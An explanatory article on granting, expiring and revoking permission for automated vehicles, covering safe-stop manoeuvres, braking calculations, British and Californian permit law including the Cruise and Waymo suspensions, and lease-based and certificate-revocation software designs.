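# Time-limited, revocable permission for automated driving, and how a vehicle stops safely when permission ends

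## What permission, expiry and a safe stop mean for an automated vehicle

Time-limited, revocable permission for automated driving lets a vehicle drive itself until a fixed time, unless the grantor withdraws the permission sooner. The grantor may be a government, the company that runs the vehicle or, for a single journey, a person on board. When permission ends, a parked vehicle need only stay where it is, but a vehicle in traffic must first stop somewhere it does as little harm as possible.

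### What the system does

The permission applies to an automated driving system (ADS). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the European Union's approval rules for driverless vehicles, defines an ADS as hardware and software that can together perform the whole "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. That task covers steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and responding to what appears on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling to other road users. It excludes choosing destinations and scheduling trips. Deciding whether a trip should take place is therefore also outside the driving task, and a permission records somebody's decision.

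Most of the field classifies these systems on a scale from Level 0, manual driving, to Level 5, automation without limits of place or weather. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the source of the scale, assigns levels by who performs the driving task and who performs the fallback, the response when the ADS can no longer continue the trip. At Level 3, the ADS drives and the person in the driving seat may read or eat, but has to take over when the ADS prompts them. At Level 4, the ADS can bring the vehicle to a safe stop without human help, so the vehicle does not need a driver on board.

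*Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Karakaya, 2024) explains that a Level 3 car may also be able to stop itself, for instance where there is a clear shoulder. But it isn't guaranteed to be able to do so everywhere it drives. Honda's Traffic Jam Pilot, a Level 3 system in Japan, must make such a stop automatically.

How a vehicle can stop safely when permission ends depends on what the person in the car still has to do. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language glossary, distinguishes trips on which a person must drive when prompted, to keep the car safe, from trips on which they must drive only to reach the destination. The stopping plan relies on the person only in the first case, because in the second the car can stop without them and they can then continue manually. A robotaxi passenger can neither take over for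 safety nor drive the rest of the way. For fully automated vehicles that people can also drive manually, European Commission rules allow switching between the two modes only at a standstill, so a person cannot take over while the vehicle is moving.

Below Level 5, an ADS works only within its operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its manufacturer designed it for. The European rules require a system to recognise conditions including rain and snow, fog, light, time of day, lane markings, the type of road and, where it applies, the geographical area. A shuttle might have an ODD of one business district, in daylight, in dry weather. If rain starts, the shuttle has reached the edge of its ODD and must stop itself, even if its operator holds a permit.

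### Ability, permission and consent

An ODD describes what a vehicle can do but doesn't give it permission to do it. Permission is authority for a given ADS to drive under stated conditions, either in law or as a record that the vehicle checks. It can be much narrower than the ODD. For example, a car may be able to drive at night on a road that the authorities have opened to it only by day. Under EU law, type-approval certifies that an ADS meets the technical requirements, while the European Commission leaves member states their right to regulate how such vehicles circulate and how safely they operate in traffic. A manufacturer may therefore hold a valid approval certificate and still have no right to run a taxi service in a particular city.

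Events in China in the spring of 2026 showed that a vehicle's ability to drive is separate from its permission to drive. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that on 31 March over a hundred robotaxis from Apollo Go, Baidu's driverless taxi service, froze on the streets of Wuhan. Police suspected a system failure, and published accounts blame that failure, rather than a cancelled permit, for the cars' inability to drive. A few weeks later Beijing suspended all new permits for automated driving nationwide. Companies could not enlarge their fleets, begin new tests or enter more cities, even though the vehicles waiting to join those fleets were as capable as before.

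The manufacturer sets a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), while an authority or operator sets its permission to drive and may want to change it at short notice. The two are easy to confuse because time of day can be an ODD condition. An engineer could enter a ban on driving after 10 p.m. as an ODD limit, and the car would behave much as if its permission expired then.

Consent is a party's agreement on which a permission depends, and a single trip can depend on consent from several parties. For a robotaxi, the authority has agreed to the service, the operator has agreed to send out this car, and the passenger has agreed to ride. Each can withdraw consent separately. Under the European rules, the ADS must give occupants a means of requesting a stop. A passenger who uses it withdraws their own consent to the ride, and the operator's licence, though still valid, does not justify keeping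 them in the car. A passenger's decision to start or continue a ride is not evidence that the car may lawfully be on that road, and it does not restore a permission that the authority has withdrawn.

### From grant to restart

A permission that can end while the vehicle is in use involves five steps.

1. Grant: someone with the authority to do so sets down which ADS may drive, where, under what conditions and until when.
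2. Check: the vehicle, or the computer that dispatches it, compares those terms with the present time, place and conditions, before the trip and again during it.
3. Withdrawal: the permission ends, either by expiry, at a time fixed in advance and with no further message, or by revocation, when someone withdraws it early and the news has to reach the vehicle.
4. Fallback: a human takes over, or the vehicle stops itself.
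5. Restart: the vehicle stays where it is until the reason for the stop has gone and whoever withdrew the permission has restored it.

The full chain is a design rather than an existing product, and no standard covers it under one name. Several of its parts exist in vehicle regulation, though regulators made them for other purposes. The European rules require an ADS to check whether its activation conditions are met, but they place that duty among the requirements on ODD boundaries. They also provide for a remote operator, a person outside the vehicle who may ask the ADS to stop but may not drive the vehicle. An operating company could send a revocation through the remote operator. The rules also forbid a stopped vehicle from moving off until self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. A self-check can establish that a camera works again but not that a ministry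 has restored permission, so a restart after a revocation would need confirmation from another source.

The connection between withdrawal of permission and fallback is missing. The European Commission calls for the vehicle to stop itself at the ODD boundary, after a failure that prevents it from driving, after an accident and when an occupant asks, but not when permission expires. The British Standards Institution's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) also omits expired permission. Its reasons for abandoning a trip are mechanical breakdown, failure of the ADS, departure from the ODD and a human driver who does not respond to a request to take over. Both lists describe something going wrong with the vehicle, its surroundings or its driver, but permission can be withdrawn when all three are in order.

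A permission check would also have to tolerate false alarms, such as a momentary loss of radio signal, so that the car doesn't halt in traffic each time. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) already has a similar rule for automated valet parking. If a brief positioning error makes a car seem to have left its ODD, the car may continue once the system has confirmed that it is still inside.

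### Stopping takes time and road

When an administrator closes a computer account, the server refuses the next request, which leaves the system in a safe state. A car at speed keeps moving after its permission ends, and if withdrawing permission only switches off the software, nobody is steering.

The minimum time and distance follow from school mechanics. Let a car travel at speed v and brake with a constant deceleration a. After t seconds its speed is v − at, which reaches zero when

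t = v/a.

Since the speed falls evenly from v to zero, the average speed during braking is v/2, and the distance covered is that average multiplied by the time:

d = (v/2) × (v/a) = v²/2a.

At 100 km/h, v is 27.8 metres per second. At a deceleration of 4 m/s², the target maximum under European rules for an ordinary stop of this kind, the car takes 27.8/4, or about 6.9 seconds, to stop and travels 27.8²/8, or about 96 metres. Doubling the speed doubles the time and quadruples the distance.

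| Speed | Time to stop at 4 m/s² | Distance to stop at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 3.5 s | 24 m |
| 60 km/h | 4.2 s | 35 m |
| 100 km/h | 6.9 s | 96 m |
| 130 km/h | 9.0 s | 163 m |

Harder braking shortens the stopping time and distance but increases the risk to the people inside and to whoever is following. For vehicles that carry standing or unbelted passengers, the European Commission generally limits horizontal acceleration to 2.4 m/s², except in emergencies or where a specific traffic rule applies. A shuttle bus braking at that limit from 50 km/h would need 5.8 seconds and 40 metres to stop.

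These figures cover only the braking. The full revocation latency, the time from the decision to withdraw permission until the vehicle stands still, also includes the time for the message to arrive and for the car to act on it. Each second of delay at 100 km/h adds 28 metres. If a human gets the chance to take over first, the wait can last longer than the braking. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which governs automated lane keeping on a Level 3 pattern, a car whose driver does not respond normally begins to stop itself ten seconds after its takeover request at the earliest. Karakaya estimates from the regulation's timetable that the whole sequence takes about 14 seconds from 60 km/h and 19 seconds from 130 km/h. Subtracting the ten-second wait leaves braking times (v/a) of about 4 and 9 seconds. A car that held 130 km/h throughout the wait would travel some 360 metres before braking and more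 than half a kilometre in total.

The formula also assumes that the car brakes steadily along its current path. A car that only brakes stops 96 metres later in a traffic lane. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reported that police in Wuhan found vehicles stopped in the middle of roads, and that online videos showed some being hit from behind. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) describes safety stops triggered by the suspected failure, minor collisions, and passengers climbing out amid traffic. Some people were stuck for up to two hours, though police reported no injuries. The incident doesn't test how a withdrawn permission would play out, because the cause was a fault and not a revocation, but it does show that a fleet can cause collisions and strand passengers in traffic when its cars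 stop without regard to where they are.

### Where the stop ends

Engineers call the planned alternative a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM), in which the ADS brings the vehicle to a stop at the lowest risk it can achieve. The manoeuvre ends in a stable, stopped state called the minimal risk condition (MRC). Karakaya points out that "minimal" does not mean "minimum", because nobody can know in advance which stop would carry the least risk when that depends on what other road users do next.

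Earlier definitions of an MRC did not always require the vehicle to stop. In 2019 eleven companies, including Audi, Baidu and BMW, published a white paper that counted both a driver takeover and continued driving with reduced capabilities as MRCs. Their example of reduced capabilities was a motorway system built for 130 km/h that slowed to 80 km/h. BSI's first definition, published in January 2020, referred only to a "state". Its second, published that June, specified a stable, stopped condition, and SAE International made the same change in 2021. The narrower meaning is more useful when permission is withdrawn, because a car that continues at 80 km/h after its permission has ended is still driving without permission.

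A safe pullover is an MRM that ends outside the traffic lanes, for example on a shoulder or in a parking space. The SAE definition of an MRC covers a standstill in the car's own lane as well as one on the shoulder. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of guidance proposed for new United Nations rules on automated driving, lists stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking spot as possible endings.

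Those UN rules replace the familiar term with "mitigated risk condition". When the UN's vehicle standards forum approved them in June 2026, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that they should enter into force in about a month, but the forum's approval did not complete their adoption. The United Nations (2026) circulated the regulation as a draft on 30 July. It counts as adopted only if no more than one-fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months, a period that runs to the end of January 2027.

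How well the vehicle can stop depends on which of its systems still work. An MRM requires a functioning ADS. After a catastrophic failure, the vehicle falls back on a cruder response. SAE International calls this a failure mitigation strategy and gives stopping in the lane as an example. When permission is withdrawn, the sensors, brakes and planning software all still work, provided that the withdrawal does not itself disable the system. The vehicle is therefore in a better position to reach a shoulder or a side street than one with a failed computer. But the ADS has to drive there, and a permission that ended all automated driving at the instant of withdrawal would forbid that manoeuvre. The terms of the permission therefore have to leave the ADS enough authority to finish the stop.

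## How governments grant, limit and withdraw permission to operate

Governments usually give permission for automated driving to a company, which decides which cars to send out. When a regulator withdraws that permission, it notifies the company, not the car. Whether a car in traffic is still authorized to finish a safe stop depends on what the permit covers and when the withdrawal legally takes effect.

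### Who holds a permit and what it covers

In Great Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows the responsible minister, the Secretary of State, to authorise automated vehicles for the road and attach conditions. Each authorisation has an "authorised self-driving entity", the company that answers to the minister for how the vehicle drives. The minister can also authorise a "no-user-in-charge feature", which drives the vehicle while nobody on board is responsible for it.

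An operator that wants to run a service resembling a taxi or a bus can apply for a separate passenger permit under Part 5 of the Act. The permit specifies the area, the vehicles and a period of up to five years, and it exempts the service from taxi, minicab and bus licensing laws that assume a human driver. Before granting a permit for a taxi-like service, the national authority needs the consent of the area's taxi-licensing authorities, which in London means Transport for London. For a bus-like service, it needs the consent of any public body that franchises the local buses.

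Much of this law is not yet in force. The Act received Royal Assent in May 2024, but the suspension procedure in its Schedule 1 did not take effect then, and the official text of July 2024 still marked it as prospective. In June 2025 the Department for Transport announced that it would bring passenger permits for pilot services forward to spring 2026 and put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027, so on that timetable the British suspension rules remain untried.

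In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues deployment permits, which let manufacturers put automated vehicles into public service instead of only testing them. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may charge passengers. CPUC (2026) approved a filing by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, effective 14 August, and described the commission's fare rules as building on the DMV's regulations and permits. A decision by either body can therefore end a robotaxi company's business in California.

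Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer of ordinary passenger vehicles must complete at least 50,000 miles of automated testing on public roads across its intended ODD before it can get a DMV permit. It must describe that ODD and certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside it. It also needs the DMV's approval before it adds a type of road, a new area or another vehicle model, raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, or changes the days or hours of operation.

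The DMV must be satisfied that the vehicles pose no "unreasonable risk", a term the regulations do not define, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech. A paper from the California State Assembly lists 36 companies with permission to test with a driver, six with permission to test without one, and only one, Waymo, with a deployment permit for driverless vehicles in service.

Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, the Federal Motor Transport Authority issues an operating permit for the vehicle, and the relevant state authority approves the area where it will drive. The state authority can therefore refuse a route without reassessing whether the vehicle works. For functions still in development, the federal authority issues separate, time-limited test permits.

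### Permits with an end date and permits without one

A British passenger permit lasts at most five years. California's deployment permit has no end date and stays valid until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the manufacturer surrenders it.

When a permit expires, the operator must apply again and justify renewal, or lose the right to drive. To end an indefinite permit, the regulator must find a legal reason and follow a procedure. Expiry is therefore stricter for operators, but a term measured in years offers little protection against a fault that appears in the third week, so both systems rely on revocation to deal with such faults.

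Under section 9 of the British Act, the minister may suspend an authorisation for a fixed period or indefinitely, and may lift the suspension at any time. When a fixed period ends, permission appears to return without a further decision, even if the company has not repaired the fault. An indefinite suspension avoids that risk because someone must first decide that the vehicles are fit to return.

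### Notice, urgency and appeal

The British minister may vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation on grounds that include a failure to meet the authorisation requirements and a traffic infraction by the vehicle. Under the ordinary procedure in Schedule 1 to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the minister must first send the company a notice of the intended action, with reasons and a deadline for reply. The minister may issue a second notice, which puts the decision into effect, only after considering the reply.

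If the need to suspend an authorisation is too urgent for the minister to consider the company's reply first, the minister can suspend it immediately and consider the reply as soon as is reasonably practicable. The same exception applies to a temporary variation, such as an added condition that lasts a month, but not to permanent withdrawal.

A second exception applies when a company no longer exists or can no longer receive a notice. The minister may then suspend or withdraw the authorisation without contacting the company, and the decision takes effect on publication or at a later stated time. However, a bankrupt company may have no staff to send a stop command to cars that private owners are still using, so the software in those cars could keep running as before after the permission has ended.

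In California, too, the DMV can act against a permit either after notice or immediately. It gives the manufacturer 30 days' written notice before suspending, revoking or restricting a permit for reasons such as inadequate insurance, misleading information in an application, failure to answer the DMV's questions, or an unreasonable risk of accident or injury. It can act immediately if the manufacturer has misrepresented the safety of its ADS or deployed functions it never disclosed, or if deployment poses an "imminent hazard". An open federal safety recall of the ADS also allows immediate action, but only against the recalled vehicles.

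| Route | Warning | Takes effect | How the company can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, ordinary | Notice of intention and time to reply | When the minister issues the final notice, or at a later stated time | Appeal to a tribunal |
| Britain, urgent suspension | None | As above | Reply after the event; appeal to a tribunal |
| Britain, company defunct | None | On publication, or at a later stated time | Appeal only on whether the company really was defunct or out of reach |
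| California, with notice | 30 days | On the date in the order | Hearing before that date, if the company asks within ten days |
| California, immediate | None | At once | Hearing within 21 days of a request; the order stays in force meanwhile |

Under the fast routes, the company stops operating first and contests the order afterwards. If the regulator is wrong, the company loses some weeks of business, but letting companies delay urgent orders by asking for a hearing would expose the public to the risk during those weeks. In California, the company must show at the later hearing why the suspension should end. A British tribunal that allows an appeal must either order the minister to undo the decision or send it back for reconsideration by a set date.

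In April 2026 California added a power milder than full suspension. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department can now impose targeted limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather. Article 3.8 also lets it cut the hours of operation or require a human test driver in the car. The DMV may use these limits when the problem does not warrant a full suspension, and may impose them immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. In Britain, the minister can similarly vary an authorisation by adding a temporary condition, provided that he or she could have granted it in that form from the start.

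### Two withdrawals in California

On 24 October 2023, the California DMV suspended two permits held by Cruise, the robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The suspension took effect immediately and covered deployment and testing without a driver. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver on board.

In its announcement, the DMV gave two grounds for its action: the vehicles were not safe for the public's operation, and Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology. The 2026 rules keep misrepresentation as a ground for immediate suspension but replace the first ground with "imminent hazard". This changes the test from whether the vehicles are safe in general to whether they pose a danger on the road in the near future.

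The suspension was legally temporary but had no end date. To regain its permits, Cruise had to satisfy the DMV that it had dealt with the problems, and it never did. Two days after the order, Cruise also stopped driverless service in its other cities, although the DMV had no power to require this. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, and the driverless service never resumed.

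Waymo's case, three years later, was narrower. The company began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025 and voluntarily paused those rides in May 2026, after its cars had driven into construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June because the software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that freeway rides resumed in July.

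The repair did not prevent further incidents. According to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026), three driverless Waymo cars entered a construction zone on 5 November, in an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

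On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state. A DMV spokesman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that repeated incursions into construction zones where people were working posed an imminent hazard, and that they had come after earlier restrictions and corrective measures. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes the order as a modification of the deployment permit, which Waymo kept.

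Waymo could still operate on city streets. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) put the company's fleet in Los Angeles alone at more than 1,000 robotaxis, all of which could keep working. On the day of the order, Waymo also suspended commercial freeway rides in its markets outside California, much as Cruise had gone further than its regulator required. Waymo's cars run the same software in every state, so a finding about it in one state is hard to ignore in another.

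The conditions for reinstatement look stricter in the DMV's statements than in its rules. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road, and it will then review whether freeway driving can resume. Article 3.8 requires data describing how the company has addressed the deficiencies, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. The rule sets no pass mark, such as a number of simulated closures that the cars must handle without error, so the decision depends largely on the department's judgement. The events of 2026 give the department reason for caution, because Waymo had already returned to freeways once after a recall, and its cars entered another closure within about four months.

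As of 20 November the restriction was still in place. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that Waymo had filed two more recalls the day before and was still working on the remedy for closed freeway lanes. Under the wording of Article 3.8, the open recall gives the DMV a separate ground for suspending the affected cars immediately, including on city streets, though the department has so far let them keep driving there.

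The other recall concerns intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, but the incident shows a weakness in restricting a fleet by type of road. The freeway ban keeps the cars off the fastest roads, but they still encounter roadworks and hand signals on ordinary streets, where the software can make mistakes too.

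Gioino reported that China stopped issuing new permits in the spring of 2026. Such a halt affects only cars that have not yet entered service, so it does not force any car to stop in traffic, but it also cannot deal with a fault in cars already in service.

### A car on the road when the notice arrives

Neither the British suspension rules nor California's Article 3.8 specifies what a car must do if its permission ends during a trip.

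Under section 9, a suspension takes effect when the minister issues the notice to the company, or at a later time stated in the notice, even if the company has not read it and no car has received the message. The vehicle then no longer counts as authorised for the purposes of section 46 of the Act, which defines the "user-in-charge". This is the person in the driving seat whom the Act protects from prosecution for how the car drives itself. On this wording, someone reading a newspaper at 70 miles per hour would become an ordinary driver, with a driver's legal responsibility, without knowing it. A car with no user-in-charge on board would lose the exception that makes it lawful to travel without one.

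Parliament addressed part of this problem in section 9, which obliges the minister to impose requirements designed to make it less likely that people unknowingly use a vehicle after its authorisation has changed. A manufacturer might meet such a requirement by showing a message on the dashboard or by blocking the ADS the next time somebody tries to switch it on. Either would help someone who is about to set off, but a warning to someone already on the motorway is useful only if it leaves them time to take over. Section 9 leaves that detail to the requirements.

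If the California DMV suspends, revokes or restricts a manufacturer's permit, the manufacturer must "cease all further deployments" of the affected vehicles. The DMV defines deployment as the operation of an automated vehicle on public roads outside a testing programme. If operation means each moment of driving, the order forbids even driving to the shoulder to stop. If it means sending a car out, a car already carrying a passenger may finish the ride, perhaps for another hour. The word "further" fits either reading. A sensible regulator would accept a prompt and careful stop, but the text does not guarantee this.

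The existing application form may offer a way to connect the withdrawal of permission to a safe stop. Each manufacturer must describe how its vehicles react when they are outside their ODD, for example by handing over to a driver, moving a safe distance from the traffic lanes, or continuing to a place where they can stop under control. The DMV can impose a restriction that shrinks the ODD. If it removes freeways, any of the manufacturer's vehicles on a freeway are immediately outside their ODD, and the behaviour described in the application could apply. However, Article 3.8 does not make this connection, and the reading does not cover a full suspension, which ends the permission without changing the ODD.

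California also has a rule for vehicles already under way in one other situation, when emergency officials close off an area. Cars inside the area must leave, and others must stay out. The rule covers a temporary zone, not the loss of a permit, but it shows that a regulation can treat cars already inside differently from those that have yet to enter.

The gap is less serious for a robotaxi fleet than for private cars. Waymo decides where its cars go, so a notice to Waymo can change all their routes. The DMV's order took effect on 11 November and the department made it public on 17 November, but the cars could stay off the freeway without passengers knowing about the order. CBS News and Kelety give the date of the order but not the hour, and neither describes what cars already on a freeway did. Private owners choose their own trips and have no dealings with the regulator, so California requires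 the manufacturer to notify them when it loses its permit, and to explain to buyers beforehand that their use of the car depends on that permit.

### What a later time or a partial restriction achieves

In Britain, the minister can set a later time for a decision to end permission to take effect, so that cars can finish their trips or park while they may still lawfully drive. The drawback is that vehicles the minister has already judged unfit keep driving until then.

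Simple arithmetic shows how the size of that price depends on what the company does meanwhile. Suppose that N cars are carrying passengers when the notice arrives, that the company takes no new bookings, and that the remaining trip times are spread evenly between zero and L hours. After t hours the number of cars still driving is

N(1 − t/L),

which falls in a straight line from N to zero. The total driving after the notice is the area under that line:

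½ × N × L.

For 1,000 cars and a longest remaining trip of one hour, the total is 500 car-hours, and the last car is off the road after one hour. If the minister instead allowed normal service to continue for a day, with 1,000 cars always on the road, the total would be 24,000 car-hours. Stopping new trips at once and suspending the permit an hour later results in about 2 per cent as much exposure as allowing another day of normal service.

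Section 9 appears to allow that sequence. The minister could issue an urgent temporary variation that bans new trips immediately, and a suspension that takes effect an hour later. The ban reduces the number of cars on the road, and the suspension ensures that none keeps driving indefinitely. This approach suits a fault that is dangerous over weeks, such as poor handling of heavy rain during a dry spell. If a fault could kill somebody within the hour, such as failing brakes, the cars should stop as soon as they safely can, without a long grace period.

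Another advantage of a partial restriction is that the car still has roads it may lawfully use. If a ban covers only freeways, a car on a freeway can take the next exit and continue on other streets, whereas a total suspension would leave it no road on which to continue. If exits are 3 kilometres apart and the car is travelling at 100 km/h, it reaches the next one in at most 108 seconds. The passenger has a slower ride but avoids being stopped on the shoulder beside fast traffic.

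But an order that applies at once forbids those 108 seconds as well. A restriction could instead state that a vehicle on the closed class of road when the order takes effect may continue to the next exit it can safely use, and a suspension could state that a vehicle in motion may continue to the nearest safe stopping place. Both provisions would need a time limit, so that a company could not treat a long ride home as part of the stop. The car would also have to receive notice that its permission has ended, but in both Britain and California the law provides for notifying only the company.

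## How software can make permission expire or be revoked

When a regulator withdraws permission, the company still has to pass the decision on to its cars, some of which may be in a tunnel, out of radio range or running with a broken modem. It can send each car an order to stop, or publish a list of vehicles that have lost their permission. It can also issue permission as a lease that lasts only a minute or so and then stop renewing it, so that permission ends on time even if the car receives no message.

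### Leases on a file server

Leases began in office computing. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes a way for workstations to keep local copies of files from a central server without ever using an outdated copy. The server attaches a lease to each file it sends out. In the paper's example, a workstation fetches a typesetting program with a 10-second lease. It can run its copy again five seconds later without contacting the server, but after ten seconds it has to check with the server first.

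Before installing a new version of the program, the server asks every workstation with a current lease to give up its old copy. If a workstation has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits for that lease to expire, which takes a few seconds at most, and then installs the new version.

For files that nearly every workstation used, Gray and Cheriton proposed that the server broadcast a renewal to all workstations at regular intervals. When the server needs to change a file, it leaves that file out of the next broadcast. It does not have to contact workstations individually or record which ones hold a lease. An operator could likewise withdraw a car's permission by leaving the car out of the next renewal.

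The Andrew file system, which Gray and Cheriton discuss as an alternative, relied on notifying workstations of each file change. If the notice failed to arrive, a workstation could keep using the old file until its next routine check, up to ten minutes later. A company's order to stop could also fail to reach a car, and if the car makes no routine check, it could keep driving indefinitely.

### A driving lease, step by step

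The following procedure applies the idea to driving. It is inferred from computer systems and does not describe a product or a legal requirement.

1. The issuer, for example the operator's control centre, writes a record that names the vehicle, its software version, the area, the conditions, the start time, the expiry time and a sequence number.
2. The issuer signs the record with a secret key. The vehicle holds the matching public key, which lets it confirm who issued the record and that nobody has altered it.
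3. Before setting off, the vehicle checks the signature and compares the record with its own identity, software, position and clock, and with the weather and other conditions. If anything fails to match, it stays parked.
4. During the trip it repeats the comparison, perhaps once a second, because the time, the place and the weather change as it drives.
5. Well before the expiry time, the vehicle asks for a renewal. If everyone whose consent the permission needs still agrees, the issuer sends a new record with a later expiry time and a higher sequence number.
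6. To withdraw permission, the issuer stops renewing. It can also send an order to stop, which is quicker if it arrives.
7. If the vehicle has no valid renewal when it needs one, it begins its minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM).

The software version lets an issuer withdraw permission from cars running a faulty release while cars running a sound one keep driving. The sequence number prevents a car from accepting an outdated lease. Suppose lease 41 allows freeways and lease 42 does not, and a delayed copy of lease 41 arrives after lease 42. The copy has a genuine signature and may not have expired, but the car rejects it because it has already accepted a higher number.

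A slow network could also lengthen a lease if the car started counting only when the record arrived. *T-Lease* (2021), a protocol for leases between computers, avoids this by having the holder start its timer when it sends the request, so a slow reply shortens the usable time. If the time runs out before the reply arrives, the holder has to apply again under a new number.

Gray and Cheriton show that a lease scheme breaks if the holder's clock runs slow or the issuer's runs fast, because the holder goes on using a lease that the issuer treats as expired. The opposite errors only make the holder give up its lease too early, which on a file server causes some extra traffic. In a car, this could cause a needless stop on a busy road, so the clock has to be reasonably accurate in both directions. *T-Lease* allows for the largest expected drift by having the issuer count a slightly longer term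 and the holder a slightly shorter one.

Clock drift is tiny over a short lease. A clock that errs by 50 parts per million gains or loses 0.003 seconds in a minute. A wrongly set clock is a larger risk, mainly when the record gives the expiry as a time of day rather than as a duration that the car counts from its own request.

Someone who controls the car's main computer could still set its clock back. A separate security chip can help protect against this. *Citizen Electronic Identities using TPM 2.0* (2014) describes how such a chip can limit how long a signing key works, as "a 'dead man's switch' of sorts". The specification doesn't guarantee that the chip's clock advances when the chip has no power. A car that relied on one would need a fresh lease each time it started up, since the clock might not have counted the hours the car was parked.

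### Checks that continue during the trip

Traditional access control checks permission once, when somebody asks to open a file or enter a system. Park and Sandhu, in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, extend the check to the whole period of use. Their model combines authorizations, which depend on who is asking and for what, with obligations, which the user must fulfil, and conditions, which concern the surroundings. It also adds continuity, meaning that checks continue during use, and mutability, meaning that use can change the facts on which permission depends.

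All of these have counterparts in a driving lease. The record authorizes a particular car with a particular software version. An obligation might require the operator to keep a remote operator on duty, and a condition might require daylight or a dry road. Mutability would matter for a trial permit that allowed 100 hours of driving, because each hour driven would reduce the hours left.

Continuous checking also needs a way to ignore momentary false readings. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026), which concerns networks of vehicles that exchange messages, offers a rule that revokes a vehicle only when its trust score has stayed below a threshold for a set time W. A single score at or above the threshold restarts the count. If the system updates scores every Δ seconds, it revokes the vehicle between W and W + Δ seconds after the score first drops.

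With W at 10 seconds and an update every two seconds, a lasting fault would lead to revocation after 10 to 12 seconds, while a five-second fault would have no effect. An operator could apply the same rule to a remote operator's link or a rain sensor. The wait does not count towards revocation latency because it comes before the decision to withdraw permission, but the car remains on the road during that time.

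### Revocation in vehicle radio networks

Road vehicles already face a version of this problem in vehicle-to-everything communication (V2X), in which cars, roadside equipment and other road users exchange short radio messages about speed, position and hazards. Each car signs its messages with temporary certificates that act as pseudonyms, making the car hard to track. If a car sends false warnings, an authority needs to revoke its certificates. Other vehicles should then no longer trust its messages, but the car is still allowed to drive.

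The authority can order the car's security chip to delete its certificates. *Formal Analysis of V2X Revocation Protocols* (2017) proposes a protocol in which the chip sends the authority a verifiable confirmation, so the authority knows the certificates have been deleted. But a car out of range can't receive the order or confirm the deletion. The authority therefore has to keep sending the order until it receives a confirmation, and it cannot predict how long that will take.

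The American design relies on lists of revoked certificates. A car holds many certificates at once, so listing each one separately would make the list very long. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018) instead proposes listing two seed values for each revoked device, from which other vehicles can calculate identifiers for all its certificates from the date of revocation onward. It also proposes that cars pass the list to one another as they drive past, so that the authority has to supply it directly to only a few cars.

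Even so, a revocation list can arrive too late, because distributing a complete one can take longer than a trip, according to *Scalable & Resilient Vehicle-Centric Certificate Revocation List Distribution in Vehicular Communication Systems* (2020). The paper puts average commuting time at 46 minutes a day. *SALT-V* (2025) proposes packing the list into a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a revoked certificate but occasionally flags a valid one. Roadside units would broadcast the filter with a signed time, typically once a second.

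The size of the filter depends on how many false alarms the designer accepts. For n revoked certificates and a false-alarm probability p, the filter needs

m = −n ln p / (ln 2)² bits.

A filter that holds 10,000 revoked certificates and gives one false alarm in a million checks takes up about 288,000 bits, or 36 kilobytes. In V2X, a false alarm makes other cars ignore a genuine message. If a fleet used the same filter for driving permission, a false alarm would stop a car whose permission was still valid, unless the car could first check the result against a full list.

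A more basic limitation is that a revoked car already on the road would have to find its own entry on the list, which it can't do if it can't download the list. In V2X, other vehicles enforce the list by ignoring the revoked sender's messages, so it works even against a car that doesn't cooperate. But other vehicles can't stop a car from driving by ignoring it. Lists are better suited to the check before a trip, when a dispatch computer or a depot gate can look up the car and keep it from leaving.

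The European standards body ETSI lets V2X certificates expire and refuses to issue new ones to a revoked car. Other vehicles don't need to store a list of revoked certificates, but the revoked car can keep using the certificates it already holds until they expire. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) puts this delay at up to seven days when cars collect a week's supply at a time. A car with a three-year supply would not request more until the three years were over, so expiry would be useless for revocation.

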